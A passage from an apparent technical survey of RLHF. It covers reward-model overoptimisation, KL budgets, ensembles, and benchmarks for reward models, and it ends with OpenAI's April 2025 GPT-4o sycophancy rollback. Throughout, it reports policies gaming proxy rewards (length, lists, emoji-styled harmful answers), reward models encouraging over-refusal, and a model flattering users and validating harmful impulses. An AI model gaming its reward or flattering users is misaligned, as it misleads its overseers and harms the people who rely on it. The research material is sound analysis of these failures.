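Reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the original policy, while each step of reinforcement learning moves on from the last. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) calculated the highest average score any method could reach at a given KL. On a safety task built from the BeaverTails prompts, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it. The paper measured the score the methods were optimising, so the result shows how efficiently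 each method uses KL, not how safe the answers were. At the high end, best-of-n needed nearly 10,000 answers per prompt, far too many for a deployed chatbot.

### Two laws for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues found that simple curves fit the gold score well if one plots it against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. With the original policy's score set to zero, the curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

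The constants $a$ and $b$ are positive, and their values depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast the answers improve at first, and $b$ measures how strongly the proxy's errors lower the gold score later.

Suppose that $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for best-of-n:

| Answers sampled ($n$) | KL | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
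| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at $d = a/2b = 2$ and falls to zero at $d = a/b = 4$. Most of it comes from the first ten answers. The gain falls slowly just past the peak, so 1,000 answers are still nearly as good as the 148 at the peak. The peak gain is $a^2/4b$, so a proxy with the same $a$ and half the $b$ allows twice the gain.

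For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the derivative is zero, and falls to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the curve can't be right for very small $d$, where its slope becomes infinite. They tested the best-of-n law more strictly, choosing its form from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then sampling up to 60,000 answers. The new scores followed the curve.

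The square root has a theoretical explanation. Solving the first section's formula for the best possible policy, $\pi^*$, gives the score as $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant. Averaging this under both policies and subtracting, Monteiro Paes and colleagues get the exact gain in the score that the policy optimises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi^* \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi^*]\big)$$

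If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the right-hand side equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. Doubling the gain then takes four times the KL, even with a perfect scorer.

Random noise in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, an answer with a proxy score two points above average has an expected gold score one point above average. Half the apparent gain is noise, but more optimisation still raises the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and the policy may then write answers so long that extra length makes them worse.

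### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

As the proxies grew, $b$ fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of their parameter count, so the peak was higher and came later. For reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly changed with proxy size.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on the test comparisons, and training on 2,000 comparisons reduced it only to 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 four times helped much less than training once on 8,000 different comparisons, with a loss of 0.684 compared with 0.655.

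*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a similar benefit from larger scoring models. Its scoring models, or judges, are language models that read two stories and name the better one, and its gold model is a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on votes from Reddit. When a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge instead of a 4-billion-parameter one, its gold rating was 163 Elo points higher, equivalent to winning about 72% of direct comparisons against the policy trained with the smaller judge. A scoring model larger than the policy can thus be worth the extra compute.

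The effect of policy size is less clear. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies declined sooner when the judges reasoned before giving a verdict. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320, while the two smaller ones were still near their best when the records ended at step 460. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies did better.

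Part of the disagreement may come from measuring training in steps instead of KL. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites another pattern, in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one when both were trained directly on preference pairs. In such methods the policy also acts as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

### How much improvement the data can support

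Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best attainable gain grows like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If $K$ is far below $\log M$, training stops before it has used all the information in the data. If $K$ is far above $\log M$, that information has been used up, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

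The proof assumes a simplified setting in which every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The policy receives the results of $M$ comparisons and picks an answer that suits the prompt. On average, the true reward of that answer exceeds $\mu$ by $\Delta$.

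The limit from KL follows from a standard inequality, which holds for any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any quantity $f$ for which the averages exist:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\|Q] + \log \mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^f\big]$$

Let $P$ describe the trained policy, $Q$ the original one, and $f = t(R - \mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen answer and $t$ is any positive number. The original policy's choice does not depend on the rewards, so under $Q$ the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

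The limit from data comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The policy knows nothing about any other answer, so those are worth only $\mu$ on average. It can do no better than pick the best of the $2pM$ it has information about. The largest of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, because values far above the mean are so rare. With a small correction for prompts that no known answer suits, the two limits combine to

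$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this upper limit. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and use the $M$ comparisons to compare every pair, which ranks all the answers. For each prompt, the policy draws about $e^K$ of the ranked answers that suit the prompt, or all of them if there are fewer, and gives the highest-ranked one. This policy stays within the KL budget and, for large $M$ and $K$, falls short of the upper limit by at most a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$. The same growth rate holds when the labels contain random errors.

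When data is the limit, the gain grows slowly as comparisons are added. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so the gain rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. Doubling the gain achieved with a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. The exact factor depends on $p$. If only one answer in a hundred suits a prompt, a thousand comparisons cover about 20 useful answers, and the upper limit rises by a factor of 1.8 between a thousand and a million comparisons.

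Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt, for up to 300,000 comparisons. They ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score for each amount of data. A line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy and 97.2% for the largest. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80.3% and a line in $M$ 57.1%.

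This is strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact square-root formula. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. If the gain follows plain $\log M$, going from a thousand to a million comparisons could double it. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because $\log M$ only ranged from 6.4 to 12.6, though with noise-free labels the square root did fit better for the larger proxies.

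The law also describes the best point on each curve, but not the decline that follows. In the simplified setting, an ideal proxy would give unfamiliar answers an average score, and the gain would level off instead of falling. But real reward models give some unfamiliar answers very high scores.

### KL limits, early stopping and fresh labels

The obvious remedy is to stop near the peak, either by ending training early or by using the KL penalty from the training objective. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the two methods had similar effects on the gold score, which depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. A larger penalty only made the policy settle sooner. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They caution that other training settings might give a different result.

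Stopping at the right time matters. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, the policy reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with an earlier version of the judge, before its specialised training, was at 542. Stopping too early also limits the policy's gains, as does setting too high a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In another experiment, they lowered the penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002, and the peak rating rose from 357 to 1,122.

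Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Developers can't calculate a specific budget from this, because nobody knows $p$ for real data and reinforcement learning uses KL inefficiently. To find where quality peaks, they need a separate measure of it, such as human ratings of answers from several checkpoints.

A KL limit can also fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this for scoring errors with a *heavy-tailed* distribution, where extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the reward model scores one in a trillion of the reference model's answers at least a million points too high. A policy that gives such answers once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises its average score by about 10 points or more. Its KL divergence from the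 reference model is less than 0.0002, and the true reward hardly changes. No practical KL limit would prevent this, but a cap on the reward model's score would.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not appear to have heavy-tailed errors. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, and the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13 and the reward by only about 0.02 points. They prove that if errors are not heavy-tailed and are also independent of true quality, loosening the KL penalty keeps improving the true reward. The falling gold scores suggest that errors are not independent of true quality in practice, which Kwa and colleagues also suspect.

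Another option is to collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model, as both Bai and colleagues and the Safe RLHF team did. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their law. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$ and the constants stay the same, the gains add up to

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d \log k$$

Every doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, $0.69\,bd$, while the labelling work roughly doubles. They did not test this prediction.

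### Ensembles of reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same answer. If their errors differ, disagreement among them is a sign that the scores may be wrong. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

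Suppose five reward models score two answers. A bad answer gets 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, and a decent one gets 0.8 from every model. The bad answer ranks higher by mean score, 1 to 0.8, but the decent one ranks higher by lowest score, 0.8 to 0. The decent one also ranks higher if half the variance is subtracted from the mean, because the bad answer's variance of 4 lowers its score to −1 while the decent answer stays at 0.8.

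*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three rules are special cases of one formula, $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, where the average runs over the models' scores and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. The formula gives the mean when $\beta$ is large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is small. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. Scoring should therefore be more cautious when the KL penalty restrains the policy less.

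Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Neither of the two cautious rules led to overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning with noisy labels, the cautious rules prevented overoptimisation with a KL coefficient of 0.01, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced the gain. Ensembles of four or five reward models were large enough.

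The extra memory required is moderate. By the previous section's estimates, four more frozen reward models of 7 billion parameters each add 56 GB to the 252 GB that ordinary RLHF needs, an increase of about 22%.

Results with real human preferences are less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on people's choices between summaries and between assistant answers. They suspected that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model would share errors, so they also pretrained five models from scratch with different seeds. In best-of-n on summaries, those selected by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. An evaluator trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons.

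Some errors remained even when the reward models were pretrained separately. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were formatted as lists, compared with about 50% after reinforcement learning against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. All five models had learned to reward these features, so disagreement between them could not reveal the problem. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that as an ensemble grows, the result approaches that of training on the average of all such reward models. Adding models shrinks independent errors with the square root of the number of models but does not remove shared errors.

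If labellers consistently miss one kind of harm, every reward model trained on their labels will miss it too, which limits what ensembles can do for safety. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a method that doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models. It penalises answers that look unlike the policy's typical ones. However, the tests covered mathematics and reasoning problems, where correctness is easy to check.

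### Can a gold model stand in for people?

With a gold model, researchers can score thousands of answers at many points along a curve. The rise and fall in those scores is probably real, since Eisenstein and colleagues saw similar declines with reward models trained on human choices. But the curves may not be a good measure of safety. The InstructGPT labellers put helpfulness first, so the gold score that Gao and colleagues tracked could rise while the answers became more dangerous. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the labels, not the gap between the labels and what people want.

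Gold models also make mistakes on the unusual answers that strong optimisation produces. When Gao and colleagues sampled 30,000 answers to the riddle, the proxy scored a sentence about potholes highest. The gold model gave that sentence 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48. In one of Raychev and colleagues' highly rated runs, 94% of the stories began with the same line.

A second evaluator can give a different result. The gold model of Raychev and colleagues rated policies trained by verdict-only judges above those trained by judges that reason before giving a verdict, by 135 Elo points in one setting and 269 in another. Those gaps would imply winning about 69% and 82% of comparisons. When a different language model compared the policies, those trained by verdict-only judges won 17 of 40 comparisons in the first setting and 25 of 40 in the second, or 52.5% overall, which is consistent with no difference.

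The synthetic results are probably too optimistic because the gold and proxy models were related. Gao and colleagues' models all came from the GPT-3 family, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining overrate the same answers. In their experiments, an evaluator trained on the same preference data also missed some of the decline that a separately trained language model detected. On the other hand, many of the proxies in the synthetic experiments were much smaller than the reward models that companies use, which exaggerates the problem.

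None of these experiments shows at what point more training makes answers more harmful by human judgment. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work, and Raychev and colleagues tested only creative writing. A developer can expect such a point to exist, but has to find it by having people rate the harm in answers from successive checkpoints, including answers to rare kinds of request that barely affect the average.

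## Why a reward model can pass its tests and still train a bad policy

Developers can also test the reward model before it trains any policy. They hold back some labelled comparisons during training and count how often the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Most public rankings of reward models report this figure, the *accuracy*. It predicts the quality of the trained policy only loosely, because the held-out answers resemble the training data while the policy soon writes different ones, and because accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. The policy can also turn out better than expected, as in Safe RLHF, where it was much safer than the cost model's error rate suggested.

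### Low error and high regret

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when a small error in the reward model guarantees a good policy. They measure the policy by its *regret*:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's average true reward, and $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest averages any policy could get. Regret is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. The reward model's error is the average gap between its score and the true reward over the training data, as a fraction of the true reward's range. A data distribution is *safe* if, for every reward model with an error of at most $\epsilon$, a policy that is optimal according to that model has regret below a chosen limit $L$.

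The first result shows that data giving every possible answer some probability are safe if the error $\epsilon$ is small enough. For a single prompt, $\epsilon$ can be anything below $L/\sqrt{2}$ times the probability of the rarest answer, and this bound is tight to within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token answers, so the rarest has a probability of at most about $10^{-47}$, and no training run reaches an error that small.

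With a realistic error limit $\epsilon$, the data are unsafe whenever some bad policy uses only answers that together make up less than $\epsilon$ of the data. A reward model can then score all other answers correctly, score these just above the best answer, and still meet the error limit. Fluri and colleagues give the example of harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. There are many such styles, and more data cannot cover them all. If there are $1/\epsilon$ styles that don't overlap, at least one makes up no more than $\epsilon$ of the data, because their shares cannot add up to more than one. At an error limit of 1%, a hundred styles are enough to make every possible dataset unsafe.

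Suppose half the answers to a dangerous prompt are refusals, 49.9% comply in plain English and 0.1% comply in the emoji style. The true reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for a harmful answer. The reward model scores the first two kinds correctly but gives emoji answers a score of 2. Its average error is 0.002, and it ranks 99.8% of comparisons between a refusal and a harmful answer correctly. Yet the policy with the highest score always answers in emojis, and its regret is 1.

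A KL penalty helps up to a point. If the reference model gives the three kinds of answer as often as they occur in the data, the formula for the best policy under the penalty gives these results:

| $\beta$ | Plain harmful answers | Emoji harmful answers | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 3.3% | 5.1% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 22.8% | 0.23 |
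| 0.1 | under 0.001% | 97.8% | 0.98 |

Making the emoji style rarer hardly changes the danger. If it made up one answer in a million instead of one in a thousand, the reward model would have to overrate it by only 0.69 points more to produce the last row's result, and the average error would fall to about three in a million. Fluri and colleagues prove a general version of this result for RLHF. If every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference model gives rarely enough, data sampled from that model are unsafe even with a KL penalty, whatever the mix of prompts. They also prove that with a penalty, a small enough error guarantees a policy better than the reference model, provided there was room for improvement.

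### How likely is the worst case?

Under the theorem, data count as unsafe if even one bad reward model fits them, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri and colleagues stress this limitation. Deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and they leave open how many of the failures seen in practice occur because a bad reward model fits the data. They call their results "weak evidence" that current methods are too immature for high-stakes use.

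Rare errors should also do little damage in short runs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO. In the simplest version of its model, training pushes an answer up in proportion to its current probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average. In the emoji example, the average score starts at 0.502. The push on refusals is $0.5 \times 0.498 = 0.249$, while the push on emoji answers is $0.001 \times 1.498 = 0.0015$, about 170 times weaker. Shang and colleagues prove that if a reward model is wrong only about sufficiently improbable answers, the policy stays close to the one correct rewards would have produced. The guarantee holds only for a limited time, and the maximum probability it allows for those answers shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

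The two results are compatible because one describes where training ends up and the other describes how it starts. Sampling adds a further limit, as InstructGPT's training run shows. It used 256,000 answers, so an answer the policy gives once in a million times would probably never have come up, while one it gives once in a thousand times would have come up hundreds of times.

A reward model can also misjudge much more ordinary content than emojis when its training data leaves that content out. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) used a reward model whose training data left out some categories of harm, including environmental damage. When a prompt asked how to hide the dumping of toxic chemicals, the model scored an answer that recommended finding a secluded spot and removing the evidence at 3.91. It scored a harmful answer about human trafficking, a category its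 training data covered, at −1.95.

Liu and colleagues propose sending people the answers on which the reward model and the starting policy disagree most. For several answers to one prompt, they standardise the reward scores and the policy's log-probabilities, then take the difference for each answer. The toxic-waste answer stands out because it had a low probability under the policy but a high reward score. This method should save labelling work, but it assumes that the starting policy is generally trustworthy and cannot catch a harmful answer that has both a high probability and a high reward score.

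### What benchmark scores predict

Public benchmarks at least test a reward model on answers from outside its own training data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. They cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. In every group but the last, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

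Safety was one of the easier parts of the test. The 21 leading models in the published ranking scored between 88.1% and 96.9% on its 450 safety prompts, compared with 35.0% to 66.3% on precise instructions. Specialised reward models with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 used as judges. But in each safety example, one answer declines and three comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would get a perfect score. The test would therefore not detect the over-refusal that the Beaver cost model encourages.

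Malik and colleagues tested how well benchmark scores predict results in best-of-n sampling, using 113 reward models and 16 answers per prompt. The average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average result on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. None of the seven tests measures safety, so the result doesn't show that a high safety score leads to safer answers. Rare errors are also unlikely to appear in a sample of 16. In the emoji example, only 1.6% of such samples would contain an emoji answer, compared with 63% of samples of 1,000.

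The benchmark was much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy, because they had started from a different model than the policy or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

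Other benchmarks showed the same weakness when tested. An earlier comparison, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), even found that among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse results after RLHF.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

Best-of-n depends only on which answer scores highest, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. If two equally likely answers score 1 and 0, the average is 0.5, and the push on the better answer is its probability times its score's lead over the average, or $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If the scores are 0.51 and 0.50, the ranking is just as accurate, but the push is 0.0025, a hundred times weaker.

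Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the *reward variance*, which is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers sampled from the policy. They prove a lower bound on the time training needs to raise the true reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the variance to the power of $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times as long. Multiplying all scores by a constant would fix the two-answer example. It is less useful when a reward model separates answers the policy rarely gives but scores the common ones almost alike, since the rare answers' scores grow too.

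For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with different shares of comparisons between the policy's own answers and between answers from a public dataset. They also made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. All scores were on a common scale:

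| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model was perfectly accurate but improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

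These correlations rest on a few reward models, one of which the team built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with the gain. The advantage of an inaccurate reward model was also temporary. In longer runs with such a model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, especially when accuracy was high on the dataset's answers but low on the policy's own. A developer who can run only one check should therefore measure accuracy on answers from the policy that will be trained.

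The variance also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, no reward model was best for all of them. The one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance. Policies trained with it gained the most as measured by their own reward model, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with those gains.

### Helpful errors and bad reasons

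Shang and colleagues, from the same Princeton group, show that some errors speed up training. Suppose a policy gives a flat refusal (true reward 0.5) half the time, a harmful answer (0) 49% of the time and a safe, useful answer (1) 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.26. Training pushes up each answer's probability according to that probability times the amount its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.12 for the refusal and only 0.0074 for the useful answer. The policy can therefore get stuck refusing for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives refusals a reward of 0, training no longer favours them, and probability moves to the useful answer.

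This trick would be risky for safety, because such a reward model no longer prefers a refusal to a harmful answer, and at first it pushes the policy only weakly toward the useful answer. The more practical result is a new error measure that gives more weight to mistakes likely to mislead the policy. In tests on three families of language models, this measure usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

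In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges that explain their verdicts, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The judges' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the results of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

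The judges' explanations differed more than their verdicts. Suppose a user says their presentation went badly. A judge might correctly prefer a comforting reply, but only because it contains a bulleted list. A policy trained with that judge can earn reward by writing lists without offering comfort. On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B gave a wrong or irrelevant reason for 36.7% of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3-14B did so for 20.1%. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges' explanations against them.

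One pair of judges is weak evidence, and Qwen3-14B may have benefited from belonging to the same model family as the policy, given what Malik and colleagues found about lineage. A judge's stated reason may also differ from what determined its verdict. Still, Lai and colleagues found that training a judge only on verdicts can make its reasons worse. This training raised Qwen3-14B's share of bad reasons on RewardBench 2 from 20.1% to 29.0%. When they rewarded the judge only if both verdict and reason were right, the share fell to 14.6%, and accuracy was 92.0% instead of 88.1%.

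### REFORM: searching for the errors

All these measures need someone to supply the test answers. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to find answers it scores wrongly.

REFORM searches for good answers that the reward model scores too low. It starts with a policy trained on the preference data, which should therefore write good answers. At each step it picks one of the policy's five most likely next tokens that lowers the reward model's score, while a second term is meant to keep the text fluent. To find bad answers that score too high, it does the reverse with a policy trained on flipped preferences. One prompt was a request for ways to attack a financial institution's computers and manipulate the market. The two answers in the original data both explained how, and the reward model scored them 3.28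 and 2.08. REFORM produced a refusal with erratic capital letters, which scored −1.21.

The search covers the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently. REFORM keeps the new answers that reverse the ranking, pairs them with the original answers, and trains a new reward model on the original and new pairs together. The new pairs added about 10% to the data. Training a new model was necessary. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead trained the existing reward model further on the new pairs alone, its accuracy on BeaverTails fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, barely better than guessing.

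Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested the method by padding answers, repeating or misspelling harmful words, and putting those words in capitals. In the published version, they report an average robustness improvement of 35% to 45%, although the earlier version noted a slight decline for capitals. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on Anthropic's data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine more mistakes, which could be chance. Gemini rated policies trained with the new reward models about as harmless as before or slightly more so.

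REFORM is weaker at finding bad answers that score too high, the errors that most directly teach a policy to do harm. Pathmanathan and Huang found more of them by considering ten candidate tokens instead of five, but the text became less readable, so they kept to five. Their robustness measure doesn't test for these errors, because it alters only the better answer in each pair and checks whether that answer still scores higher. According to Shang and colleagues' analysis, scoring a good answer too low usually does little damage, unless it is the best one available.

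The search also relies on its two policies to distinguish good answers from bad ones. If the labellers missed a kind of harm, the policy trained on their preferences may write harmful answers of that kind, and REFORM would then treat them as good answers that should score higher. The search also cannot find failures in a category of harm that is absent from the prompts. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that no search through text can produce every failure, and suggest having people label the answers it finds before retraining.

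## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in the company's tests, but it made the model flatter people so much that OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or praising users when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. OpenAI explained the incident in a short post on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May.

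### Four days in April

The release reached all users on Friday 25 April, and complaints about unearned praise began immediately. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

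Late on Sunday, as a stopgap, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The new wording, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published, included the instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, and finished about 24 hours later.

The restored version was still somewhat sycophantic, although OpenAI described it as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The company didn't want to go back further because the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones.

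OpenAI treats the incident as a safety matter because the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company's stated concerns are mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and many had begun asking it for deeply personal advice, a use OpenAI had not focused on. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Those cases span months and several versions of the model, so they are not evidence about this update, which was live for only a few days.

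### How a new signal can reverse the training

The update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It calls this an early assessment, and did not give the weights on the signals or results from a training run without the new signal. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

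An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer −1, the user signal scores it +0.8, and both score a frank answer 0. The reference model flatters 10% of the time. The first section's formula for the best possible policy, with $\beta = 0.1$, then gives these results:

| Weight on the user signal | Total score of the flattering answer | Flattering answers after training |
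|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.03% |
| 1.25 | 0 | 10% |
| 1.5 | +0.2 | 45% |
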